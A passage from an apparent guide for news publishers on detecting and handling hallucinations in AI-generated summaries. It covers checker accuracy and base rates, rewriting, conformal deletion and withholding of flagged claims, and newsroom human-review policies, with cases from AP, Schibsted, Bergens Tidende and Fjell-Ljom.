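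A model from another developer is less likely to make the same mistake, although models learn from much of the same text and their errors overlap. Liu and colleagues tested several ways of combining judges and found that a majority vote of the best three did worse on source errors than the best one alone, because the two weaker judges could outvote it. Using the strongest judge's verdict and passing only its least certain cases to the next judge worked better. This raised balanced accuracy from 82.7% to 84.6%, still at a few percent of the cost of gpt-6-sol. The team chose the share of cases to pass on using the same texts it tested on, but the result was at most half a point lower on held-out texts.

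This arrangement can't catch an error that the first judge is sure about. Across all the kinds of hallucination in the study, 69% of gpt-6-sol's errors came with a stated confidence of at least 90%. For most of the decision models, the share was between 10% and 30%.

### How accurate checkers are in tests

Many published tests report an F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flags that are right, and recall, another name for the catch rate. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high. A checker that catches 82% of bad texts and is right in 60% of its flags has an F1 of 2 × 0.82 × 0.60 / (0.82 + 0.60), or about 0.69.

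Those figures are for the best detector on TRIVIA+, a benchmark that Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues published in May in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026). It consists of answers that models wrote from supplied documents, some of them very long. The team tested model judges, agreement between samples and a specially trained detector on TRIVIA+ and three older benchmarks. No detector reached 0.7 on TRIVIA+, on the question-answering part of RAGTruth or on a smaller set called Dolly. Agreement between samples did worst on RAGTruth, where it caught over 90% of the bad answers but only about one in five of its flags was right.

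On the remaining benchmark, HaluEval, every detector scored above 0.8, and the trained one scored 0.996. HaluEval's makers got its wrong answers by telling a model to write them. Deliberate errors look different from the ones that models make by accident, and a detector can learn to recognise their style. A publisher choosing a checker should therefore ask the vendor where the errors in its test came from.

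Every detector did worse on long sources. F1 was 0.09 to 0.23 lower on sources of over 5,000 characters (around 800 words of English) than on those of under 1,000. A plain model judge had the smallest drop, from 0.71 to 0.62. Many news features are longer than 800 words, and so is almost any report or court filing.

The judges in that study date from 2024, and newer ones probably score above 0.7. The error rates in the table of judges above correspond to F1 scores from 0.76 to 0.79. The comparison is rough, because Liu and colleagues used more of RAGTruth than Chen and colleagues did, and F1 depends on the share of bad texts in a test.

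Examples labelled by people can make a judge much more accurate. FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues built, shows the judge other summaries of the same article in which people have already marked the hallucinations. On FaithBench, a set of summaries chosen because earlier detectors disagreed about them, this raised the best balanced accuracy from 69% to 84%. The method works well for comparing models on a fixed set of articles, but it can't do much for breaking news, because nobody has labelled other summaries of the story yet. Even with the examples, the judge flagged 34 of the 84 summaries whose additions people had called benign.

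All of these scores are measured against human labels, which are often wrong. When Chen and colleagues trained people to label TRIVIA+, a single annotator was right only about 77% of the time, so they collected up to six opinions per sentence. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had two models recheck two older collections of labelled news summaries, and asked two people to settle the disagreements. Where the models agreed on a label that differed from the original, the adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases in one collection and 55 of 63 in the other. The samples are small, and the adjudicators had co-written the paper and seen the models' reasons, which may have swayed them. Still, some of the errors that benchmarks count against checkers are evidently mistakes in the human labels.

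Scoring a judge against labels written by a model instead of people makes the evaluation less reliable. In one comparison by Chen and colleagues, this change raised a judge's F1 from 0.69 to 0.93, though the judge itself hadn't improved. The higher score reflected its agreement with the other model, including where that model was wrong.

Even with perfect labels, scores from different benchmarks would be hard to compare, because a vendor's 95% and a rival's 80% may measure different things. Some benchmarks score whether a checker can tell that a text contains an error, others score its judgment of each claim, and others score whether it finds the exact words at fault. Belikova and Rykov give an example of the last kind in which the same output scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marks errors by character, word, name or sentence.

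### Why most flags can be wrong

A checker with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if bad texts are rare. The peer reviews illustrate this effect of the base rate, which is the share of texts that are bad.

Lin and colleagues also had two experts check 1,161 real, human-written reviews against the papers they discussed. The experts found hallucinations in 20 of them (1.7%). The team then ran a detector that it had trained on planted errors. The detector flagged 272 reviews, including all 20 with hallucinations, so only about 7% of its flags were correct.

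Claude Opus 4.7, with no special training, flagged 20 reviews, of which 17 (85%) were bad, and missed three other bad reviews. Its false alarm rate was 0.3%, compared with 22.1% for the trained detector. That difference is beyond doubt, but the difference in catch rates is much less certain because there were only 20 bad reviews to find. The model caught 17 of them, so its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%.

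Three numbers determine the share of flags that are right: the base rate b, the catch rate r and the false alarm rate f. Out of all texts, r × b are bad and flagged, and f × (1 − b) are sound and flagged. The share of flags that are right is the first divided by the sum of both:

share right = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The next table applies this to the two checkers from the peer-review test and two of the judges from the RAGTruth test, assuming that their catch rates and false alarm rates do not change with the base rate. The two tests used different kinds of text, so the table does not show which checker is best overall.

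| Checker | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Flags right if 1.7% of texts are bad | If 10% are bad | If 30% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | 100% | 22.1% | 7% | 33% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 0.3% | 85% | 97% | 99% |
| Perplexity Decider | 68.5% | 3.2% | 27% | 70% | 90% |
| gpt-6-sol | 94.1% | 28.8% | 5% | 27% | 58% |

When bad texts are rare, a checker's false alarm rate matters far more than its catch rate, because nearly all the texts it checks are sound. Benchmarks usually contain many bad texts, which makes this problem easy to miss. In a test where about half the reviews had planted errors, 87% of the trained detector's flags were correct. On real reviews, only 7% were, partly because real errors were rare and partly because the detector raised more false alarms on real text.

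A checker therefore gets less useful as drafts improve. If a publisher switches to a better model and its share of bad drafts falls from 10% to 2%, the checker will flag fewer real errors but raise about as many false alarms, so staff may think it is broken.

A checker can be worth using even if few of its flags are right. The trained detector reduced 1,161 reviews to 272 without missing a bad one, which would be very useful if a missed error were very expensive. Suppose looking at a flagged text costs £2 of somebody's time, a missed error costs £100, and the person always spots the error. Looking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 2%, and would break even at 49 false alarms for each real error.

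A checker's score usually isn't a reliable probability, so a publisher can't set its threshold directly from that sum. For most of the decision models that Liu and colleagues tested, average confidence was 4 to 12 percentage points higher than accuracy, and for gpt-6-sol it was 16 points higher. To correct for this, the publisher can run the checker on drafts that people have already labelled, group the drafts by score, and count how many in each group contain an error. If 6% of the drafts that score around 0.9 do, the publisher can use 6% as the probability of error for that score.

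The random sample of 300 drafts described in the last section may be too small to measure the checker's catch rate. If 30 of them are bad and the checker catches 24, its catch rate in the sample is 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 61% to 92%. The publisher will need to collect more bad drafts from production. Planting errors would be quicker, but as HaluEval shows, planted errors can be much easier to catch than real ones.

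### Schibsted's second model

The Norwegian media group Schibsted runs a check like this every day. At VG, its largest newspaper, one model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day, and a second model checks the suggestions before any journalist sees them. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, reports that in October the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. Trattner discloses that Schibsted helps fund the research centre he directs, and his information on the system comes from the company.

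The rejection rate of one in six can't be read as an error rate, because it doesn't show how many of the rejected attempts were really faulty or how many faulty ones got through. Trattner also doesn't say what faults the second model checks for. It might reject a headline for being too long as well as for being false.

Very different situations would produce the same rejection rate. Suppose 15% of the attempts are faulty, and the second model catches 95% of them and wrongly rejects 3% of the good ones. It would reject about 17% of all attempts, and 85% of the rejections would be right. If instead only 5% are faulty, and the model catches 90% of them but wrongly rejects 13% of the good ones, it would again reject about 17%, but only about a quarter of the rejections would be right.

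Schibsted could find out which is closer to the truth by having people label a random sample of the rejected attempts and another of those that passed, without telling them which attempts were rejected. The first sample would show what share of the rejections were correct, and the second how many faults still reach the journalists. The second sample would have to be larger, because faults should be rarer in it.

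## Rewriting, deleting or withholding flagged text

When a checker flags a claim, the publisher can have the model write the whole summary again, rewrite the claim, delete it, or publish no summary. In the Eastmere draft, the flagged claim is that engineers said the pool repairs will cost £2 million, and rewriting it would mean giving Tom Brannick's estimate correctly.

### Generating the text again

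Generating a new draft is the easiest option to set up, and it requires only another draft and another check. However, it discards the correct sentences along with the wrong one, and the new draft may contain a different error. It works best on mistakes that the model makes only occasionally. If the model tends to wrongly attribute repair estimates to engineers, it will probably do so again.

Repeated attempts also give wrong drafts more chances to get past the checker. Suppose 90% of a model's summaries of a difficult article are wrong, and the checker misses 31.5% of bad texts and flags 3.2% of sound ones, as Perplexity Decider did in the test described earlier. The chance that the first draft is wrong and passes is 0.9 × 0.315, or about 28%. If the publisher allows three attempts and publishes the first draft that passes, the chance of publishing a wrong summary rises to about 57%, assuming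 the attempts are independent. A retry is much safer on an easy article, where the first flag was probably a false alarm.

Models seem to revise text better when they are told what was wrong with it. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026), a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, turned hospital notes into discharge instructions. Clinicians who didn't know which method had produced each text counted 29 hallucinations in the first versions, 31 when the model revised its work without a checker, and 22 when a checker pointed out the unsupported passages.

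### Rewriting only the flagged claim

A successful rewrite keeps the most information. In the Eastmere draft, readers would still learn what the repairs might cost, and who said so. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, set out the retrieve-and-revise method that later systems build on:

1. A language model reads the text and writes questions about everything in it that needs checking, such as "When did the Dock Road pool open?"
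2. A program searches the web for each question and keeps the most relevant passage it finds.
3. The model compares the answer in the text with the answer in the passage. If they agree, the text stays as it is.
4. If they disagree, the model finds the words at fault and changes as little as possible. The program rejects edits that change more than 50 characters or half of the text.

A publisher that only wants a summary to match its article can skip the search and use the article as the evidence.

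On answers to factual questions, RARR raised the share of fully supported sentences from 35% to 43%, according to human judges, and completely preserved the intended meaning of 90% of the texts. An older editing system called EFEC raised the share of supported sentences to 48%, but preserved the meaning of only 16% of the texts, often because it cut a whole passage down to one sentence. A publisher comparing rewriting systems therefore needs to measure how well they preserve meaning as well as how much they improve factual support.

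RARR could also turn a correct statement into a wrong one. In one case, it replaced NBC with MeTV as the network that first broadcast a 1980s television series, because a search result mentioned MeTV's reruns. When it found no evidence for a claim, it tended to leave the claim unchanged, so invented details could remain in the text.

Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, used two models from different developers to check news summaries. Both models received the first 2,000 characters of the article, Wikipedia entries and web search results, and scored each claim from 0 (fully supported) to 1 (fully contradicted). If a claim's average score was above 0.5, a third model rewrote it, for up to three rounds.

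The system corrected few of the errors. On 100 summaries, 57 of which contained a small planted error, average factuality rose from 81 to 82 out of 100. It rose from 67 to 69 on the summaries with errors and stayed at 99 on the correct ones. Correcting two to four of the 57 errors would produce changes of about that size. The scoring rule may be part of the reason, because it averages two judges' scores, so a claim that one judge scores 0 can't average more than 0.5. The system took about a minute per summary. When the researchers used a different model for the rewriting, it made no edits.

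Human ratings in the same study look much better, but they are hard to reconcile with so few edits. Three evaluators rated the factual reliability of 50 summaries on a five-point scale, and the average rose from 3.72 to 4.08. At least five of the 50 summaries would have had to go from the lowest score to the highest for a handful of corrections to produce that increase.

The hospital study gives clearer evidence that rewriting can add errors. Its two checkers were MedCAT, which matches medical terms in the note and the summary, and a language model given a list of error types to look for.

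| Version | All hallucinations | Contradicted facts | Unsupported medications | Unsupported numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 29 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Revised without a checker | 31 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Revised with MedCAT | 25 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Revised with the language-model checker | 22 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The first versions contained no unsupported numbers, so revision must have introduced the ones that appeared later. Revision without a checker removed most contradictions but added a similar number of unsupported medications. These counts are small, and a larger model might make fewer such mistakes, but they show why a publisher shouldn't assume a rewritten text is safer than the original.

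Seethakantha and colleagues also trained the model to prefer the revised summaries to the first versions. This cut the count to 15 without any rewriting when the model was used. The method is attractive for a publisher that can train its own model, because a single round of training replaces the rewriting of each text.

### Checking again and stopping

After a rewrite, the checker has to read the whole text again, because a correction can make another sentence wrong. One of RARR's test passages stated that Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number of fingers to four but left the conclusion, which no longer followed.

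Checking and rewriting can go on indefinitely if the model keeps replacing one error with another, or if the checker keeps flagging a correct sentence. Piya and Beheshti (2026), in *AgenticSum*, stop their system for summarising clinical notes when the average score for support from the source barely changes, a check flags no new sentences, or the system reaches a fixed number of rounds.

The text may still contain errors when the loop stops under any of these conditions. Some sentences may remain flagged, and Xie and Ni's system returns its latest version after three rounds even if that version fails the check. A publisher should delete or withhold any text that is still flagged. It would also be sensible to have a different checker approve the final version, since repeated rewriting may produce wording that satisfies the first checker without fixing the error.

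Twenty-three people compared Piya and Beheshti's summaries with an ordinary model's and rated the severity of the hallucinations at about 2.0 on a five-point scale, down from 3.9 for the ordinary model. But they saw only three pairs, and the ordinary summary in each was already known to contain hallucinations. The system also shortened the notes before writing from them, so rewriting may not explain all of the improvement.

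### Deleting claims with a statistical guarantee

Deletion needs no new wording, so it is less likely than rewriting to add a false statement. A publisher still has to decide how suspicious a claim must be before deleting it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to choose that threshold so that a known share of texts will contain no wrong claims. Their method, conformal factuality, is named after conformal prediction, a statistical technique for putting limits on a model's errors.

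Suppose a publisher will accept an error in 10% of its texts and has 99 drafts in which people have labelled every claim as right or wrong. A checker scores each claim, with higher scores for better support. For each draft, the publisher finds the lowest threshold at which every claim scoring above it is right. This is the score of the highest-scoring wrong claim, or zero if the draft has no wrong claims. In the Eastmere draft, if the only wrong claim is the one about the engineers, which scored 0.24, the threshold is 0.24. If the labeller also marks the claim about the council's vote as wrong because the draft leaves out the possible buyer, the threshold rises to that claim's score, 0.81.

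The publisher then sorts the 99 thresholds and takes the 90th smallest. In each new draft, it deletes every claim that scores at or below that number. In general, for n labelled drafts and an error allowance α, the publisher takes the threshold in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, which here is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

The rule works because the new draft also has a lowest safe threshold, though it is unknown. If the new draft comes from the same process as the labelled ones, its threshold is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions when all 100 thresholds are sorted. The publisher's threshold therefore has a 90% chance of being high enough.

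The guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 90%, every claim left in a new draft is right, meaning that the labellers would have accepted it. This requires the labelled drafts and the new one to be exchangeable, so that every order of the 100 drafts is equally likely. The 90% applies to whole texts, not to the share of claims that are right within each text. An empty text counts as right.

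The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 drafts that the publisher might have labelled. For any one set, the true rate will usually be between about 83% and 95%. Labelling more drafts would narrow that range, and is also necessary for a stricter target. With 99 drafts, the smallest possible allowance is 1%, and the threshold then depends entirely on the worst draft.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, using 50 questions from each of three collections. At first, about a quarter of its short biographies were free of errors. Deleting around half of the claims raised that share to about 80%. On ordinary search questions, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

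The guarantee holds for any checker, even one that scores claims at random, but a poor checker will delete many correct claims to reach the target. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tests systems that search several times before answering a question. Claims were scored by a simple measure of similarity to the question and the retrieved documents. At a 95% target, about 96% to 97% of answers counted as right across six combinations of model and question set. But in the worst combination, fewer than 10% of the answers had any text left, and only 72% of those were fully supported.

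In that combination, a stricter target hardly improved the answers that still had text. At an 80% target, 65% of answers still had some text, and 70% of those were fully supported. Raising the target to 95% emptied most of the remaining answers, but the fully supported share of those left rose by less than two percentage points. The tests used only 60 questions from each set, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a publisher using this method should still check what share of its non-empty texts is correct.

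New texts often differ from the labelled ones, and the guarantee then no longer applies. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set thresholds using labelled GPT-4 text and applied them to text from other models. The share of correct texts could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some correct claims in new texts with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the labelled texts brought the share back to the target, but left many more texts empty.

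A new model, a new prompt or a major news event could have a similar effect for a publisher. Labelling a few recent drafts every week would help reveal the change, and a publisher that switches models needs a new set of labelled drafts.

### What deletion leaves out

Deletion can remove the main point of a story. If the publisher deletes statements that score below 0.85, the Eastmere summary no longer mentions the council's vote, which scored 0.81, but still mentions the cracks in the roof and the opening date. Every remaining statement is true, but readers don't learn that the pool may close.

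Measuring this loss requires a list of the facts a text should contain, and such lists rarely exist for news. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) used Formula 1 racing, where timing data can be used to list the relevant facts about a decision, such as when a driver stopped for new tyres. The study had six leading models explain such decisions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Some models left out so much that the results show what a very cautious text looks like, even though nobody deleted anything from the explanations.

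In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 was the most precise model. The data supported 89% of its claims, but it made only about four claims per explanation and covered only 46% of the relevant facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less precise, at 82%, but it made about 12 claims per explanation and covered 84% of the facts. A publisher that measured only errors would have chosen Grok, although it ranked last when the study gave precision and coverage equal weight. In English, Grok covered 84% of the facts, so publishers should measure coverage separately in each language.

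Telling the models to include everything lowered average coverage from 60% to 47% across five models in English. Santillana also describes a rewriting loop that lists both the errors in a draft and the specific facts it omits. A news publisher could similarly mark the essential claims in an article and check that they remain after any deletions.

Some deletions also make the remaining text misleading. Suppose a summary reads: "Eastmere council has voted to close the Dock Road pool in June. It will stay open if a buyer comes forward." If the checker wrongly gives the second sentence a low score, deleting it makes the closure sound certain. The labellers may well have accepted the first sentence as right on its own, in which case the guarantee does not cover this error.

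Mohri and Hashimoto give an example of a similar loss. GPT-4's original answer listed several people named John Estes and included a note that it was unclear which one the question was about. The filtered answer described only a blues musician, with no sign that the name was ambiguous. Keeping a statement and its condition together as one claim when splitting the text would prevent some of these errors. The publisher should also check the whole text after deletion, because a sentence beginning with "it" may now refer to the wrong thing, and a model used to smooth over the gaps can introduce new errors.

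### Publishing nothing

Withholding a flagged draft is the only option that can't give readers a misleading version of it. But it also withholds the draft's correct material, and any errors the checker misses are still published.

The threshold determines both how much gets published and how much of it is wrong. If b is the share of drafts that are bad, r the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

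share published = (1 − r) × b + (1 − f) × (1 − b)

The first part of the sum is the number of bad drafts that get published, so dividing it by the total gives the error rate among published texts. The next table applies this to 1,000 drafts, 100 of them bad, using the two judges' error rates from the previous section. The two judges behave much like one checker run at a lenient threshold and then at a strict one.

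| Policy | Texts published | Wrong texts published | Sound texts withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 0 |
| Withhold what Perplexity Decider flags | 903 | 32 (3.5%) | 29 |
| Withhold what gpt-6-sol flags | 647 | 6 (0.9%) | 259 |

Moving from the lenient policy to the strict one stops about 26 more errors but withholds 230 more sound texts, or about nine for each extra error stopped. That might be worthwhile for medical advice, but probably not for football results.

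Some checkers can also abstain, giving no verdict when they are unsure. In *HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025), the checker skipped the 11% of summaries it was least certain about, and the share of its flags that were right rose from 71% to 80%. However, the reported scores imply that the share of errors it caught in the remaining summaries fell from 85% to about 77%, so abstaining made its flags more reliable but did not make its approvals safer. The test used HaluEval, whose errors were written deliberately, so results on real drafts could be quite different.

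A publisher should either withhold the skipped texts or send them to a reviewer, because the checker couldn't assess them. Withholding them reduces the share of texts published by up to the share skipped.

A good checker would probably withhold the most summaries on complicated stories, where readers may want them most, because errors in the EBU's test were far more common on some subjects than on others. When a publisher withholds a summary of a finished article, it can show the article's opening lines instead. On-demand answers often have no substitute, so the product has to show a message that it can't answer.

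## Choosing which texts a person reviews, and who reviews them

A checker passes some drafts with factual errors and rejects some accurate ones, so most publishers also have people read at least part of what their models write. A publisher can review every draft, only the riskiest, only those the checker flags, or a random sample.

The next table compares these policies for a hypothetical batch of 1,000 drafts, 100 of which contain errors. Of the 1,000, 200 are on risky subjects, such as crime or health, and 40 of those 200 contain errors. The two checkers have the same error rates as in the RAGTruth test. Reviewers are assumed to spot every error, though real reviewers don't.

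| Policy | Drafts a person reads | Wrong drafts nobody reads | Of these, on risky subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Review risky subjects | 200 | 60 | 0 |
| Review what Perplexity Decider flags | 97 | 32 | 13 |
| Review what gpt-6-sol flags | 353 | 6 | 2 |
| Review a random sample | 100 | 90 | 36 |
| Review risky subjects, plus what Perplexity Decider flags among the rest | 265 | 19 | 0 |

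The combined policy in the last row requires about a quarter as much reading as a full review, and none of the errors it leaves are on risky subjects. Reviewing a random sample stops very few errors and is mainly useful for measurement.

### Reviewing every draft

Almost all newsroom guidelines on AI require human supervision, according to a study of 17 countries that Reisjå and Løvlie (2026) cite in *The GenAI Catch-22*. The rule is easy to explain and doesn't require anyone to predict which drafts will be wrong.

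The Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, adopted a strict version in August 2023. In *Standards around generative AI*, Barrett told AP staff to treat any generative tool's output as "unvetted source material", which means applying AP's sourcing standards before using it. At the time, staff could experiment with ChatGPT but not use it to create publishable content. Barrett told Poynter (2023) that a reporter who generated an article summary would have to edit it like any other copy.

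AP has since allowed more uses. America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards* describes experiments that begin with an AP journalist's work and end with an AP journalist editing the result. AP's Spanish translation staff edit the stories that a model translates into Spanish. By July 2026, AP journalists could use AI for tasks such as document summaries, headlines and story summaries, as long as a journalist reviewed every output, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). AP then announced another update, which White's *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI* (2026) lists in October. A publisher borrowing AP's rules should therefore start from the current version.

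Reisjå and Løvlie followed four Norwegian newsrooms through the 2025 parliamentary election: the newspapers VG and Dagbladet, and the public broadcasters TV 2 and NRK. They interviewed the manager responsible for AI at each newsroom before and after the vote, and they interviewed five journalists who worked on election quizzes. Reisjå was on leave from a job at NRK and had once worked for VG, which helped with access but could have biased the study.

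All four newsrooms required a person to approve AI-generated content before publication, with any exceptions clearly marked. Their managers differed in how many errors they would accept. The managers at Dagbladet and VG said their organisations needed to become more tolerant of errors, and Dagbladet's manager said that during experimentation "some mistakes will happen here and there". TV 2 and NRK, which have public-service obligations, were more cautious. TV 2's manager said two or three errors in every story would not be acceptable. NRK had an internal policy against offering its audience any service that used generative AI.

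None of this gives a reviewer a usable limit. Two or three errors per story would be a disastrous rate at any newspaper, so ruling it out still permits almost any lower rate. An approval rule also leaves open how closely the person must read. An editor who only glances at a summary for clumsy phrasing would follow the rule as fully as one who checks it against the article line by line. A target such as "no more than one wrong summary in 500" would at least let a publisher test whether its reviews are careful enough.

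The Daily Beast, an American news site, has one of the stricter written policies. Its *Code of Standards on Artificial Intelligence* requires journalists and editors to take part at every step, rigorous fact-checking before publication, and training for the staff who do the checking. Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, reports that the site tried using AI to write its "cheats", 150-word summaries of news stories. The experiment had guardrails, but an error still got through.

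One error is hard to interpret without knowing how many summaries the site published. Semafor's *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* reports that Business Insider had published fewer than a dozen AI-written stories under editors' supervision when one needed a minor correction. That sample is too small to give a reliable error rate, since one correction in 11 stories is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 40%. Both cases show only that errors can still be published when a person is required to review every text.

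Volume is the main practical limit on reviewing everything. NRK had hoped to use AI to check the claims in 10,000 TikTok videos during the campaign, but its manager concluded that nobody could go through 10,000 AI-generated fact-checks by hand, just as nobody could go through the videos. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, for which Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics, reports the same problem at Scroll, an Indian news site. Sannuta Raghu of Scroll said staff were getting tired because they had to examine AI-assisted text more closely than they otherwise would. Scroll now limits how much of it they are expected to review.

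A limit like Scroll's makes sense for any publisher that reviews every draft. A model can produce almost unlimited drafts, and without a cap, reviewers have less time for each one. The publisher can set the cap based on how much time reviewers have. If two people each have an hour a day and a careful review takes four minutes, they can review 30 drafts a day, so the system should generate no more than that.

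### Reviewing the riskiest drafts

A publisher that can't review everything should start with the drafts where review will prevent the most harm. The expected harm from a draft is the chance that it contains an error multiplied by the damage the error would do. Suppose a football summary has a 10% chance of an error that would cost the publisher £20, and a summary of a criminal trial has a 3% chance of one that would cost £2,000. The expected harm is £2 for the football summary and £60 for the trial summary. If both take the same time to review, the publisher should review the trial summary first, even though it is less likely to be wrong.

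Nobody will know these figures precisely, but a few simple signs can stand in for them:

- The subject affects both the chance of an error and the damage. In the EBU's test, answers about a trade war had faults far more often than answers about a football tournament.
- Named people can suffer real harm, especially when their names appear near words like "accused" or "charged".
- Numbers matter most when readers may act on them, as with CNET's savings example.
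- The size of the audience multiplies the damage. A phone notification may reach everyone who has the app, while few people may open the article behind it.

A publisher can also lower the risk by limiting the audience. Under its *AI Policy*, Newser keeps its AI-generated stories off its homepage grid and out of its list of popular stories, and labels them clearly. Newser says in the policy that mistakes are inevitable. A mistake does less damage when fewer people read it, but a story can still spread through search engines or social media.

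Searching drafts for simple signs, such as names, figures and words about crime, is probably a safer way to choose which ones a person reviews than asking a model to decide what is important. NRK wanted software to check politicians' claims during live debates. A debate might contain 300 claims, of which NRK's journalists thought perhaps three were worth checking, and the software could not identify them. Searching for simple signs will select far too many drafts, but it is less likely to miss an important one.

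Fjell-Ljom, a small local newspaper in Røros, Norway, arrived at a version of this policy by trial and error. Since January 2026 it has used AI on several hundred stories, for tasks such as summarising documents, rewriting press releases and drafting articles. Its editors report that the models invented quotations, mixed up dates and sums, lost important context, and stated conclusions more firmly than the sources did (Vold, 2026, *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* ["The newsroom must own the workflow, not just the test"]).

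The editors asked for a summary of the minutes of a meeting, and several times the summary contained quotations, although the minutes had none. The content of these quotations was not exactly wrong, but nobody had said those words. Adding a step in which the model checked the quotations in its own answer reduced the problem. The exact-match test described earlier would be more dependable here, since a document with no quotation marks can't supply a quotation. It would also fit Fjell-Ljom's general policy of preferring fixed rules to generative AI wherever they can do the job.

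The newspaper Fjell-Ljom found that errors occurred when the task was unclear, the model lacked context, or nobody had decided where a person had to check. A person now has the final say whenever a task calls for journalistic judgement or an assessment of sources, or an error would have serious consequences. The newspaper also runs its models on its own computer and controls when they change, so a supplier's update can't make its decisions about which tasks are safe out of date.

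The account has no error counts or review times, so it can't show how much the new workflow helped. The editors say they have tested a lot on their own tasks but have not yet built a fixed set of tests to rerun when a model, instruction or workflow changes.

### Reviewing flagged drafts, and sampling the rest

Reviewing only flagged drafts saves the most time when errors are rare and the checker seldom raises false alarms. A flag can also show the reviewer which claim is doubtful. But nobody reads the drafts that pass, so if the checker consistently misses a type of error, such as a dropped condition, reviewers will never see it and may conclude that the model no longer makes it.

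Reviewing a random sample of the drafts that pass can expose such errors, as well as patterns that can't be seen in a single text. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, told the Reuters Institute that a reader can't tell from one translation whether a system uses male pronouns too often, but can from 10,000. Factchequeado, a fact-checking organisation for Spanish speakers in the United States, itself evaluates its chatbot every two weeks, in addition to regular automated tests that it negotiated with the supplier.

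Sampling is useful even for a publisher that reviews every text, because a second reviewer can read some of the texts that the first reviewer approved. Without this second review, the publisher knows how many errors its reviewers corrected but not how many they missed.

### Bergens Tidende's short versions

The time a review takes depends heavily on who does it. One example is the Norwegian regional daily Bergens Tidende, whose reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. The paper doesn't currently allow AI to write these stories, but a model writes a short version of each finished one. The reporter who wrote the story is responsible for checking the short version, and then an editor checks it too.

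Trattner asked the paper's development editor how long this takes:

| Task | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Reporter checks the AI's short version | A few seconds to two minutes |
| Editor checks it | One to two minutes |
| Reporter writes a short version by hand | Three to five minutes |

These are one editor's estimates, and nobody timed the work. Bergens Tidende, like its owner Schibsted, helps fund Trattner's research centre.

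If the estimates are right, the reporter saves between one minute and nearly five on each story. At 15 to 20 stories a day, the whole newsroom saves about 15 to 100 minutes. An editor would presumably also check a story the reporter wrote. If not, the editor's time must be subtracted from the saving, and in the worst case the two checks would take four minutes to replace three minutes of writing.

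The editor guesses that about one in ten short versions needs a fix, or roughly two a day. Usually the grammar is clumsy or the version leaves out what the reporter considers the most important point. Hallucinations "almost never" occur, and as far as the paper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way.

Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted, told Trattner that hallucinations are "surprisingly common". She was speaking about AI-generated content in general, while the Bergens Tidende editor was speaking about summaries of finished stories. Trattner suggests that the narrow task may produce fewer errors and that reporters who know the story may spot them faster, but he can't separate the two explanations. The reporters may also miss some errors. Bergens Tidende could test this with fairly little effort, because it produces 300 approved short versions in 15 to 20 days,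 enough for two careful readers to estimate how many errors remain.

The checks are fast because the reporter already knows what a correct summary would contain. At 240 words a minute, a 100-word summary takes about 25 seconds to read. Anyone who hasn't read the story needs to read that too, which takes more than three minutes for an 800-word article. An outsider would therefore spend about as long reading the article as the reporter would spend writing a summary. The editor probably needs only one or two minutes because they already know the story or trust the reporter's check.

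Knowing the story also helps a reviewer notice omissions. A reporter who attended Tuesday's Eastmere council meeting will probably notice that the summary leaves out the possible buyer. An outsider who checks each statement in the summary against the article will find them all there, and may approve the summary.

### Reviewers who did not do the reporting

A reviewer who doesn't know the material has to learn it first, and may still miss errors. Both things happened during the Norwegian election, when the four newsrooms each published a quiz that matched voters with parties. Their quiz makers used AI for tasks such as searching and summarising the party programmes. Readers completed NRK's quiz 2.9 million times and TV 2's 918,000 times, in an election with 3.2 million votes.

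TV 2 assigned its quiz to a student intern because its experienced political journalists had other work. She had training in assessing AI output and asked follow-up questions whenever an answer looked wrong to her, but she didn't always check answers that looked right. She told Reisjå and Løvlie that the quiz had four or five errors, which she attributed to insufficient checking or a mistaken definition. She would have preferred to do the work by hand if she'd had time.

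She also missed a slanted question. The AI had used the phrase "working capital", which opponents of Norway's wealth tax use as an argument. An economics journalist noticed the phrase when the quiz went round for comments, and the intern removed it. The reviewer had to know who uses the phrase and why, and comparing the question with a source might not have helped, because a party programme could well contain those words.

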